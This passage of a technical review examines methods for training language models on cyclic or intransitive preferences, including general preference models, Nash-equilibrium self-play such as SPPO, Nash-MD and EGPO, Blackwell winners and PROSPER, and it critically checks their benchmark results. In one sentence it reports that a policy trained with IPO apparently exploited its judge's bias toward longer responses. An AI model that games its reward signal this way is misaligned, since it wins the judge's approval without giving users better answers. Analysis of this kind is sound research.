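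Huang and colleagues built similar datasets and added a fourth response that beat the other three. The hybrid model and a four-dimensional General Preference Model both first learned to recognise the best response, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner and reached a higher final accuracy. A two-dimensional General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle, as expected from its geometry. The researchers again chose a different attribute for each link in the cycle, so the result is stronger evidence for the hybrid model's design than for its usefulness on real preferences.

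### Tests on ordinary comparisons

Zhang and colleagues found a larger improvement over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench with the smaller language model. Accuracy with Gemma 2B rose from 74.9% to between 80.3% and 82.3%, depending on the number of dimensions. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 90.6% to between 91.4% and 91.9%.

This gain probably has little to do with cycles. Each RewardBench item has one preferred response and one rejected response, so a single score could in principle rank every pair correctly. The extra dimensions may have made the small model easier to train.

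The advantage also mostly disappeared when Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model themselves and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses:

| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, 2 dimensions | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, 4 dimensions | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, 2 dimensions plus reward | 57.6% | 71.0% |
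| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, 4 dimensions plus reward | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The hybrid model scored highest with both language models, but it beat the best alternative by only 1.2 and 0.9 points. Changes to its design had effects of similar size. Huang and colleagues removed each of three features in turn from four versions of the model, and accuracy went up in three of the twelve cases. For example, the larger Llama version scored 71.3% without the fixed vector length, higher than any complete version.

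They also emphasise the hybrid model's lead on questions with several equally good answers. The scores in this category are all multiples of 1/102, which suggests that it has 102 items. If so, the hybrid model beats the best alternative by a single item with each language model.

### Effects on a trained policy

A better preference model should also produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with two self-play methods, the existing SPPO and their own GPO. In both, the policy learns from comparisons among its own responses. They used AlpacaEval to compare the trained models' responses with those of GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge.

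Judges tend to favour longer responses, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate that adjusts for this. The table shows both after the third round of training, with the Bradley-Terry result first and the General Preference Model second:

| Preference model size and method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1%, 45.6% | 40.0%, 36.1% | 2,136, 2,498 |
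| 2B, GPO | 44.2%, 48.3% | 42.2%, 37.7% | 2,151, 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9%, 41.6% | 42.6%, 39.5% | 1,948, 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6%, 41.5% | 40.4%, 39.0% | 1,969, 3,249 |

Over all three rounds, policies trained with the General Preference Model had the higher win rate in all twelve comparisons but the lower length-controlled win rate in ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers. But the simpler explanation is that training with it made the policy's responses longer, and the judge favoured longer ones. The policy with the longest responses scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, below both the matching Bradley-Terry policy (8.26) and the original model (8.03). When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the training method for length, policies trained with the two preference models had almost identical length-controlled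 win rates, 45.55% and 45.51%.

Huang and colleagues used length-controlled win rates as their main AlpacaEval measure. With a preference model based on Gemma 2B, their full method reached 44.8%, 1.75 points higher than the same hybrid model with SPPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry and 42.1% for the General Preference Model. Both alternatives used SPPO, so the Arena-Hard differences combine the effects of the hybrid model and the new training method.

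The new method changes the weights of its two parts, the reward difference and the cyclic part, during training. In the recommended version, the reward difference has 2, 1.71 and 1.58 times its normal weight in the three rounds, while the cyclic part has 0, 0.29 and 0.42 times its normal weight. With a preference model based on Llama 3.1 8B, this version gave a length-controlled win rate of 41.9%, compared with 40.6% when both parts kept their normal weight throughout. Swapping the two sets of weights, so that the cyclic part dominated, lowered the rate to 38.7%. Huang and colleagues take this as a reason to teach the ranking first and the cycles later. But the cyclic part never reached half its normal weight in the better version, so the policy seems to have benefited mainly from the ranking.

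## Training a policy when no response is best

A reward model cannot represent a cycle, so a policy trained on its scores follows whatever ranking the model learned. Several research groups instead train the policy directly on comparisons. They treat training as a game between two policies and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists even when every response loses to some other response, but it may have to choose among responses at random.

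### The game between two policies

Two policies each write a response to the same prompt. The first policy's payoff is the aggregated preference for its response over the other, and the second policy gets the rest, so the payoffs add up to 1. Write P(π beats π′) for the first policy's average payoff over prompts and responses. Munos and colleagues define the goal of training as

max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

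The policy should do as well as possible against the opponent that is hardest for it to beat. For a single prompt, the solution is the von Neumann winner. When both players use it, neither can gain by changing policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Developers usually also want the policy to stay close to the reference model they started from. With this penalty, the payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

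where μ is the reference model, KL measures how far a policy has moved from it, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Each player pays for its own drift.

Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, while the original game can have several. In that equilibrium, the probability of each response y is proportional to

μ(y) × exp(P(y beats π) / τ)

where π is the equilibrium policy itself. For the averaged probabilities of A, B and C, and a reference model that writes each response a third of the time, this gives:

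| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.8% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| 0.1 | 38.0% | 29.6% | 32.5% |
| 0.01 | 42.0% | 12.3% | 45.7% |
| None | 28.3% | 13.2% | 58.5% |

A strong penalty keeps the policy near an even mix, so A gets the most weight because it does best against an even mix. As the penalty weakens, the policy moves towards A, and C gains because it is the only response that beats A. The response users see most often therefore depends on the strength of the penalty.

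The penalty also weakens the guarantee. At τ = 0.1, a policy that always wrote A would beat the equilibrium policy 51.2% of the time. It would gain nothing in the penalised game, because the added penalty for moving further from the reference model would outweigh the extra wins.

### Why self-play goes in circles

Self-play, the obvious way to find the equilibrium, trains the policy against its own latest version, but the policy may cycle without ever settling. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock will switch to paper, then scissors, then rock again, because each option beats the one before it. The average of any three consecutive versions still plays each option a third of the time, which is the equilibrium.

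Smaller steps do not solve this. A standard gradual update, called multiplicative weights, multiplies the probability of each option y by

exp(η × P(y beats the current policy))

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The step size η controls how fast the policy moves. Suppose the policy plays rock 50% of the time and the others 25% each. With η = 1, paper rises to 28.2%, scissors falls to 22.0%, and rock barely changes at 49.8%. Once paper is common, scissors starts to rise, and later rock.

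The policy also drifts away from the equilibrium as it circles. Near the even mix, each update with η = 1 increases the distance by about 4%, and a full circle takes about 22 updates. With η = 0.1, a full circle takes about 218 updates and still increases the distance by about 9.5%.

The average over all versions does approach the equilibrium, and with a suitable step size the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. To use that average, a developer could store every version and pick one at random for each prompt. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, consider storing so many large models impractical. Much of the later research is therefore on methods whose final version approaches the equilibrium.

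### Using win rates as rewards

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a developer needs to train only one policy. Two players who start with the same policy in a symmetric game would make identical updates, so the second adds nothing. Their practical method works as follows:

1. The policy produces an output.
2. A judge compares it with a queue of recent outputs, typically 10 to 100.
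3. The win rate against the queue becomes the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. The new output replaces the oldest one in the queue.

The queue works only when every output is for the same task. A language model answers different prompts, so using the queue would require it to write several responses to each prompt.

Swamy and colleagues built cycles into two of their experiments. In the first, three groups of voters each ranked three options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. Self-play found the von Neumann winner almost exactly across many group sizes, while a method that kept retraining a reward model always ended up near a single option.

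The second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface, and the judge compared where the robot finished. A position lost to any position in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, the position further from the centre won. No direction is best under this rule, and by symmetry the von Neumann winner should spread evenly over all of them. During training, the robot swept out full circles with a radius of about 10, so it covered the directions evenly over time. But each version of the policy favoured one direction and would have lost to a version slightly ahead of it.

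When Swamy and colleagues reversed some verdicts at random, self-play matched the reward-model method on some control tasks and did noticeably worse on others, probably because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise. The researchers did not test language models.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapted the idea to them. Their method, SPPO, repeats these steps:

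1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. PairRM, a small pairwise judge, compares them, and each response gets an average win rate.
3. The method keeps the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores.
4. Training adjusts the policy so that, for each kept response, log(new probability / old probability) is close to η × (win rate − ½).

A response that wins half the time should therefore keep its probability. This rule approximates the multiplicative update, so the theoretical guarantee again covers only the average policy, but the researchers ran three rounds and used the last policy.

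Length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 17.1% to 28.5% for Mistral 7B and from 22.9% to 38.8% for Llama 3 8B. The closest comparison for Mistral is a model that the company Snorkel trained with the same judge and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on preference pairs but assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Snorkel's model reached 26.4%, so most of Mistral's improvement did not require a method that can handle cycles.

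In another test, Wu, Sun and colleagues estimated win rates from only the two kept responses instead of all five. The result was 28.3%, almost the same as with all five. If cycles among the five had mattered much, discarding most of the comparisons would probably have changed the result more.

The quality of a policy that wins the game also depends on the judge. With PairRM as the judge, the final SPPO policy lost to one trained with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which fits preference probabilities without assuming Bradley-Terry scores. But the IPO policy scored only 20.1% on AlpacaEval. Its responses were longer, and the researchers think it exploited PairRM's bias toward longer responses.

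### Getting the final policy to settle

In Nash Learning from Human Feedback, Munos and colleagues change the opponent. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, pits the policy against a blend of itself and the reference model:

1. Train a preference model that reads two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first.
2. Form the opponent by multiplying the policy's probabilities, raised to the power 1 − β, by the reference model's, raised to the power β, and rescaling.
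3. Have the policy and the opponent each write a response, and get the predicted preference between them.
4. Make the policy's response more likely if it wins more than half the time, after subtracting the penalty for drift.

With β = 0 this is plain self-play, and with β = 1 the policy trains only against the reference model. Values in between pull the policy back towards a fixed point, which counteracts the outward drift. If the step size shrinks at the right rate, the KL distance between the final policy and the equilibrium is at most

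8 / (τ²(T + 1))

after T updates. For τ = 0.1, getting this bound down to 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates. The proof also assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately, which is not true of a neural network.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The policy with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others. It won 59.8% of comparisons with a policy trained on a reward model, 59.2% with one trained by plain self-play, and 83.7% with the one trained only against the reference. The researchers caution that this does not prove the game is better than a reward model, because the two approaches relied on different trained models.

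Extragradient Preference Optimization makes a trial update to the policy and measures each response's win rate against the trial version. It then returns to the starting policy and uses those win rates for the real update. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the trial version plays more paper, which makes rock a worse choice. The real update lowers rock to 48.6%, compared with 49.8% under plain self-play. Near the even mix with η = 1, each update reduces the distance from the equilibrium by about 4%, so the policy spirals inwards even without a penalty.

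Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a penalty and exact win rates, the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. Noisy win rates leave some error but do not slow convergence. But each step requires two updates, and the theory requires sampling evenly from all possible responses, which they approximated by making the policy's output more random.

In a language model test with Gemma 2 2B, the method's best version beat the reference model 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD. It won between 53.3% and 56.0% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. The preference model that guided training also judged these comparisons, so the win rates are a better measure of success at the game than of response quality.

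*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies plain self-play in neural networks. It proves that self-play converges if the penalty is strong enough, but leaves open whether this condition is necessary or only a weakness of the proof. For rock-paper-scissors with multiplicative updates, the penalty does need to be strong enough relative to the step size. With a penalty strength of τ = 0.01, the policy spirals inwards only if the step size η is below about 0.24.

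Nash Prox adds a penalty for moving away from a slowly updated copy of the policy. If this penalty is ten times the original one, the limit on η in the example rises to about 2.3. The extra penalty does not change the final policy, because it disappears once the policy and its copy agree.

They trained Gemma 3 4B and had a larger Gemma model judge the results. Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons with DPO and 56.3% with IPO, using versions of DPO and IPO that collect new comparisons during training. They left out Nash-MD and Extragradient Preference Optimization, whose existing code would have needed around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

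Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that training against one opponent at a time causes oscillation, so they train the policy against a weighted group of its own earlier versions. If that group plays rock, paper and scissors equally, no option has an advantage, so win rates no longer move the policy. However, their convergence guarantee still applies to the average policy. They report better results than earlier two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks.

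### Whether the experiments contained cycles

Most of these papers cite cyclic preferences as a motivation, but few of the experiments establish that there were any:

| Experiment | Evidence of cycles |
|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues, three options | Built in |
| Swamy and colleagues, robot | Built in |
| Munos and colleagues, summaries | Very weak cycles among the trained policies |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues, AlpacaEval | Possible with PairRM, but not measured |
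| Zhou and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | None among the trained policies |
| Tiapkin and colleagues, synthetic games | No Bradley-Terry model fits, so cycles are possible |
| Tiapkin and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | None among the trained policies |

Every cycle among the 14 summarisation policies includes the reward-model policy beating plain self-play, which it did 51.1% of the time. In one cycle, plain self-play beat a policy averaged over training 51.2% of the time, and that policy beat the reward-model policy 51.0% of the time. In another, plain self-play beat Nash-MD with β = 0.5, which beat the reward-model policy, both 50.1% of the time. Even with 2,500 comparisons per pair, each of these win rates would be at most about one standard error above 50%.

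Zhou and colleagues describe the preferences they study as non-transitive. Their evidence is that Magnetic Preference Optimization did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model (71.9% versus 72.8%) but beat Nash-MD directly, with 53.6%. This slightly violates strong stochastic transitivity, but it is not a cycle, because both methods beat the reference model. All the policies in their comparison can be ranked consistently.

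In the Gemma 3 results, online DPO, which assumes Bradley-Terry scores, beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, although Tiapkin and colleagues show that online IPO is equivalent to self-play in the preference game. This may be because frequent new comparisons make the two approaches more alike. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a reward model updated often enough may lead to the von Neumann winner on average.

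There is good evidence that game-based methods can handle cycles in small constructed problems and can produce competitive language models, but little evidence that the models' performance depends on handling cycles.

### The case for randomised answers

Liu, Long and colleagues, who proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, also show that the unpenalised equilibrium policy gives different answers to the same prompt exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats every other by majority. They regard this variety as an advantage. Since a Condorcet winner is rare among many responses, they conclude that training on the game will probably preserve some minority preferences without any added incentive for variety.

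Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of people and three responses. Each group has a preference between only one pair of responses, and together these preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives the three responses 30%, 35% and 35% of the time. A policy that maximises a reward model's score would always give the same response, and a small change in group sizes could change which one.

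Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend the same policy in *Jackpot!* because it follows majority preferences. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always produces it, while a reward model can rank that response second.

The equilibrium policy protects minorities only when no response wins a majority against every alternative. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the policy always writes that response, and the other 49% have no influence. A developer who wants each answer to appear in proportion to its support needs a different goal. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that no smooth transformation of the pairwise preferences can make the game always achieve such a target.

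The same paper examines Smith consistency, which requires a policy to write only responses from the Smith set. The original game satisfies this because a policy that sometimes wrote a response from outside the set would lose to a von Neumann winner chosen from within it. That winner would beat the outside response and at least break even against the policy's other responses. With a penalty, Smith consistency holds only approximately, because every response the reference model can write keeps some probability.

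### The case against them

A policy that mixes A, B and C still gives each user only one of them, and under a majority vote that response loses to another by two votes to one. Swamy and colleagues reply that no choice can satisfy everyone, but a mix avoids leaving the same large group dissatisfied every time.

That reply is stronger when the votes come from people than from attributes. Taking turns can be fair to groups of users, but attributes such as honesty and brevity aren't owed fairness. A user who gets a less honest answer to a medical question doesn't benefit from other users getting a more honest one.

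Votes also don't reflect the size of score differences. Raising A's helpfulness score from 3.5 to 35 leaves the equal mix of A, B and C unchanged, with an average score sum of 16.7, although always writing A would give 38. Averaged probabilities partly reflect the size of the differences. With the higher score, A beats C 51.3% of the time and becomes the Condorcet winner, so the policy always writes A.

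Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. They assume each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model, where β sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. For large β, Nash Learning from Human Feedback has a distortion of about β/2, the lowest any method can guarantee from comparisons alone. Standard reward-model training and DPO have a distortion of at least about β, and it can be far higher when training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

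This is a good defense of the game when a developer has only comparisons. It is less persuasive when attribute reward models are available, because their scores contain information about stakes that the votes leave out.

As in best-of-N selection, the equilibrium depends on which responses are available, so the training target can change when the policy starts producing a new kind of response.

The existing mix is still an equilibrium after any number of new responses are added, as long as it wins at least half the time against each of them. Munos and colleagues also argue that reward models are more sensitive to added responses, because a Bradley-Terry score depends on which other responses were in the training data. The preference between two given responses doesn't depend on the other responses, although a trained preference model may still predict it poorly for kinds of responses it has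 rarely seen.

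## Training on several attributes without merging them

The preference games described so far start from one aggregated preference, so the developer merges the attributes before training. A developer can instead keep a separate win rate for each attribute and train the policy to maximize its lowest win rate. This removes the cycles that merging causes, but self-play is no longer a reliable way to train, and a minor attribute can count as much as an important one.

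### The Blackwell winner

Ideally, a policy would win at least half of its comparisons on every attribute against every opponent, but when attributes conflict, often no such policy exists. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021), Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues therefore have the developer define a target set of acceptable combinations of win rates. The Blackwell winner is the mix of options whose win rates are closest to this set against the hardest opponent. It is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956.

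The simplest target is a win rate of at least one half on every attribute. If distance from this target is the largest shortfall on any attribute, the Blackwell winner is the mix with the highest guaranteed win rate on its worst attribute.

Bhatia and colleagues give an example with two options and two criteria that disagree completely. Suppose response X always beats response Y on helpfulness, and Y always beats X on honesty. The policy writes X with probability p, and the opponent writes X with probability q. The policy's win rates are:

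- on helpfulness, ½ + (p − q)/2
- on honesty, ½ − (p − q)/2

If the policy always writes X, an opponent that always writes Y wins every comparison on honesty. An even mix of X and Y wins at least 25% of the time on each attribute against any opponent. No other mix guarantees as much, so the even mix is the Blackwell winner.

A weighted average of the two attributes cannot single out this mix. If helpfulness has weight w, X beats Y with probability w. The von Neumann winner is X when w is above one half and Y when it is below. When w is exactly one half, all mixes tie.

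For A, B and C, the Blackwell winner also differs from the von Neumann winner of the averaged probabilities:

| Policy | A | B | C | Lowest win rate on any attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11.9% (honesty, against B) |
| Von Neumann winner | 28% | 13% | 59% | 21.0% (helpfulness, against A) |
| Blackwell winner | 41% | 32% | 27% | 28.3% (on each attribute, against its best response) |

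### Why the order of play matters

*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains the minimax theorem as the result that, in a game with a single payoff, it makes no difference who moves first if both players choose their mixed strategies optimally, even though the second player can respond to the first.

With X and Y, the order matters. If the opponent has to reveal its mix first, the policy can copy it and win 50% of the time on both attributes. If the policy goes first, the opponent can always write whichever response the policy writes less often, so the policy can guarantee at most 25%.

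The theorem fails because a policy's worst win rate across attributes doesn't average over a mixed opponent's responses, as its win rate on a single payoff does. For example, an even mix of X and Y has a worst win rate of 25% against X and 25% against Y, but 50% against an even mix of the two, because on each attribute its losses to one response balance its wins over the other. According to *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021), the minimax theorem requires the payoff to curve in the right direction for each player, and taking the worst of several payoffs preserves this for only one of them.

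Self-play's guarantee fails for the same reason. A policy that always writes X already does as well as possible against a copy of itself, so self-play doesn't push it away from X, even though Y beats X on honesty every time.

Blackwell's solution was to repeat the game. If a player can reach the target whenever it moves second, it can bring its average payoffs close to the target over many rounds, even if it has to move first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that this result does not directly apply to language models. The result assumes exact best responses, but training adjusts a neural network only approximately, and widely used training pipelines do not implement Blackwell's method.

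### Choosing the target

Even when the attributes are kept separate, someone has to choose how they trade off, and the target set specifies that choice. Bhatia and colleagues give two example target sets for a car that can be driven for comfort or for speed. One requires a 40% win rate on both attributes. The other requires at least 30% on each and a combined total of at least 90%. A target set can also require a minimum weighted average, so the Blackwell winner includes ordinary weighting as a special case.

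Their user study shows how much the choice of target set matters. Fifty people compared five driving styles on five criteria, such as predictability and collision risk, and gave an overall preference. Style C won overall and under all nine weightings that the researchers tried. Two target sets that the researchers had fixed in advance produced different mixes of the styles. In a second round with 41 people, 66% preferred the first mix to C, but 71% preferred C to the second. The result favouring the first mix had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence because the researchers tested two mixes.

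Mixing may also help language models less than the study suggests. The simulated car chose a new style every 18 time steps, so a rider could experience several styles in one drive, but someone who asks a language model a question gets a single response.

### How PROSPER works

Bhatia and colleagues calculate the Blackwell winner for a short list of options. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea to language models, which can write far too many responses to list. Their algorithm, PROSPER, looks for the policy π that maximises

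min over attributes k and opponents π′ of [ P_k(π beats π′) + β KL(π′, μ) ]

where P_k is the win rate on attribute k and μ is again the reference model. Here only the opponent pays a penalty for moving away from it. Without the penalty, an opponent that could choose both the attribute and the responses might make every policy look bad. Each update has three steps.

**1. Calculate the opponent.** For a given attribute, the penalty gives the hardest opponent an exact formula. It writes each response y′ with probability proportional to

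μ(y′) × exp(−P_k(π beats y′) / β)

The opponent therefore gives more weight to responses that tend to beat the policy's. The developer can estimate this opponent by comparing the policy's responses with samples from the reference model, and so doesn't need to train a second model.

**2. Find the worst attribute.** Substituting this opponent into the objective gives each attribute a single value:

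−β log(average of exp(−P_k(π beats y′) / β) over the reference model's responses)

Zhang and colleagues prove that no weighted combination of attributes is harder for the policy than the hardest single attribute. The developer can therefore calculate the value for each attribute and take the lowest. The developer does this separately for each prompt, so prompts can have different lists of attributes.

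**3. Update the policy by regression.** Each response gets a target, which is its win rate against the opponent on the worst attribute. For two responses z and z′, training minimises the squared difference between

(1/η) × [log(new/old probability of z) − log(new/old probability of z′)]

and the difference between their targets. If the fit is exact, this is the multiplicative update from self-play, with a different opponent.

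Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy and the reference model both start as an even mix of A, B and C. The values are 0.356 for helpfulness and 0.392 for both honesty and brevity, so helpfulness is the worst attribute. The opponent writes A 93% of the time. Against it, A wins 52% of the time on helpfulness, B 21% and C 9%. An exact update with η = 1 changes the policy to 42% A, 31% B and 27% C. Honesty then has the lowest value, so the next update favours B.

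The theoretical guarantee depends on the regression fitting well at every step. If it does, at least one of the policies produced during training comes close to the best possible value. After T updates, the gap is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus a term for regression error. The regression term is larger if the best policy often writes responses that the reference model rarely writes. The proof does not show which policy comes close, and "best" is defined against opponents subject to the penalty, so the guarantee does not cover every possible opponent equally.

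### Training results

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 3B version on prompts with checklists, using Qwen3-14B to compare responses on one item at a time. Their baseline, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, scores each response on every item and adds up the scores with weights chosen by a language model. They also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER. One asks the judge for a single joint verdict on the whole checklist, and the other always uses the reference model as the opponent. GPT-5 mini judged the final benchmarks:

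| Model | Arena-Hard (7B) | AlpacaEval (7B) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (7B) | AlpacaEval (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 | 24.1 |
| Weighted-sum baseline | 42.6 | 41.4 | 17.2 | 26.2 |
| PROSPER, joint verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 | 24.7 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 | 35.8 |

PROSPER clearly beats the weighted sum, but the size of its lead is uncertain. A separate test of the baseline's published 7B model gave a length-controlled score of 28.1, which would cut PROSPER's lead on that measure from 20 points to about 10. The researchers used Arena-Hard to decide how many response pairs to keep for training, so its scores are not a fully independent test.

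In the 7B comparison, PROSPER differs from the baseline in several ways. The baseline scores responses one at a time and trains with DPO on the best and worst response, while PROSPER uses pairwise verdicts and regression. For the 3B model, Zhang and colleagues reimplemented the baseline with PROSPER's regression method. PROSPER still led by 9.6 points on AlpacaEval, so the training method alone doesn't explain the gain.

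### Whether handling cycles explains the gain

Comparisons with simpler versions of PROSPER give mixed evidence on whether separating the attributes helps. With the 7B model, the joint verdict did as well as separate attributes on AlpacaEval and slightly better when length was controlled, so most of the AlpacaEval gain at this size did not require separate attributes. But separating them added five points on Arena-Hard, and with the 3B model it added 11 points on AlpacaEval. Separate attributes probably help in some settings, but the experiments do not show why the benefit varies so much.

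The fixed-opponent version comes closest to testing how cycles are handled. It compares every response with the same reference model, so each response has one win rate per attribute and the preferences on an attribute cannot form a cycle. Letting the opponent adapt raised the 7B model's scores by 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 4.2 on AlpacaEval, and the 3B model's score on AlpacaEval by 1.0. But an adaptive opponent also gives the policy harder comparisons, which could help even if the judge were perfectly consistent.

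No experiment varied the amount of intransitivity while keeping everything else the same. One could do this by training separate policies on prompts with and without measured cycles, matched for difficulty. If PROSPER's advantage came from handling cycles, it should be larger on the prompts that have them. It is also unclear whether focusing on the worst attribute is better than averaging, because no tested version averaged the verdicts on separate items while keeping PROSPER's judge and training method.

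Separate verdicts also take a lot of compute. Judging took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs for each pass through the data, while training the policy took about three hours on eight. Attribute reward models would need much less compute than the judge.

### The cost of guarding the worst attribute

The main reason to focus on the worst attribute is that it can get worse while the average improves. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) makes this argument for policies that serve users with different priorities. Suppose a change in the policy helps each user with common priorities and harms each user with rare ones by the same amount. The average improves because fewer users are harmed than helped, but the worst case gets worse, so the change scores lower under a worst-case objective.

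The change would still lower a worst-case objective even if the gain were a hundred times the loss. A developer may want this for a safety attribute, but it is harder to defend for formatting. If a policy wins 45% of comparisons on formatting and 46% on factual accuracy, PROSPER's next update for that prompt depends only on formatting. With the weighted-sum baseline, the developer can give formatting a low weight.

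Noise makes this worse, because an attribute measured unreliably can look like the worst one by chance. Suppose accuracy has a true win rate of 45% that the developer measures precisely, while tone has a true win rate of 50%, measured with a standard error of 15 points. Tone will appear to be the worst attribute 37% of the time. PROSPER averages repeated verdicts to reduce this problem, but it estimates each attribute's value from only two responses by the policy and two by the reference model.

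Maximising the guaranteed win rate on the worst attribute also does not necessarily favour balanced responses. Suppose X scores 4 on helpfulness and 0 on honesty, Y scores the reverse, and Z scores 2.9 on both. Under Bradley-Terry probabilities, the Blackwell winner is an even mix of X and Y, because the mix guarantees a win rate of 25.9% on the worst attribute, while always writing Z guarantees 25.0%. Most developers would prefer Z. PROSPER's penalty can correct this, because it limits how far the opponent can specialise. Against an opponent that writes the three responses equally often, Z wins 57% of the time on each attribute and the mix wins 47%.

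Improving one attribute can lower another. In the example of A, B and C, the first update raises the policy's win rate on helpfulness but lowers its win rate on honesty against B from 29.6% to 27.7%. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves that, for small updates, an objective improves if responses that score well on it also tend to get a high training score, and declines if they tend to get a low one.

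They also tested nine ways of combining objectives on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. One of them, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, concentrates on the objective furthest behind. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight methods, including this one, made the responses shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum had this problem. These results are only indirect evidence about PROSPER, because the methods combine scores instead of pairwise win rates. But they suggest that focusing on the weakest objective does not reliably keep it from getting worse.

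Someone also has to choose the list of attributes. For PROSPER's training data, a language model chose them. Exact duplicates do no harm, because repeating an attribute does not change which one is worst. Votes and sums, by contrast, count the duplicate twice. But each new attribute is another chance for something minor to become the worst attribute.

A developer who wants more control can require a minimum average score on some attributes and maximise a weighted sum of the others, as described in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). Once an attribute meets its minimum, training no longer favours raising it further. The developer has to choose the minimums and weights, but this makes the priorities explicit.

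### Matching vote shares with several reward functions

A developer can train several policies that each follow a consistent ranking, instead of training one policy to satisfy every attribute. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) propose this for disagreements between people. They learn a small set of weighted reward functions and aim for pairwise calibration, which means that for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A above B should equal the share of annotators who prefer A.

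A weighted set of reward functions can reproduce a preference cycle even though each function ranks the options consistently. For example, three equally weighted functions with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB match a majority vote in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No set can match a three-option cycle if the shares preferring A to B, B to C and C to A average more than two thirds, because a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences.

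Finding a perfect match is computationally hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, but an approximate match needs few functions. If a developer could copy the rankings of k randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 annotators would be enough to keep it to 0.01. The developer doesn't know these rankings, so Halpern and colleagues instead add one reward model at a time, training each on the errors left by the previous ones.

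They tested this on four datasets with up to eight reward models. Two to four were usually enough to match the vote shares better than any single reward function that always sides with one response in each pair. Such a function is easy to beat, because it has to treat a 60% majority as if it were 100%. A single Bradley-Terry model can also predict probabilities between 0% and 100%, but the comparison doesn't take that into account. The comparison is fairer as a test of what a policy would do, since a policy trained on one reward function tends to write whatever scores highest.

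Matching the vote on every pair does not guarantee that each response appears as often as people would choose it. Suppose half the annotators rank the responses ABC and half CBA. The vote on every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts B first. If half instead rank them BAC and half CAB, the vote on every pair still splits evenly, but half the annotators put B first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data alone are not enough to distinguish such cases, and that rankings of larger sets would be needed.

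With the resulting policies, a developer can show the user several responses, let the user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Unlike a von Neumann winner, the last option can give minorities some influence even when one response wins a majority against every alternative.

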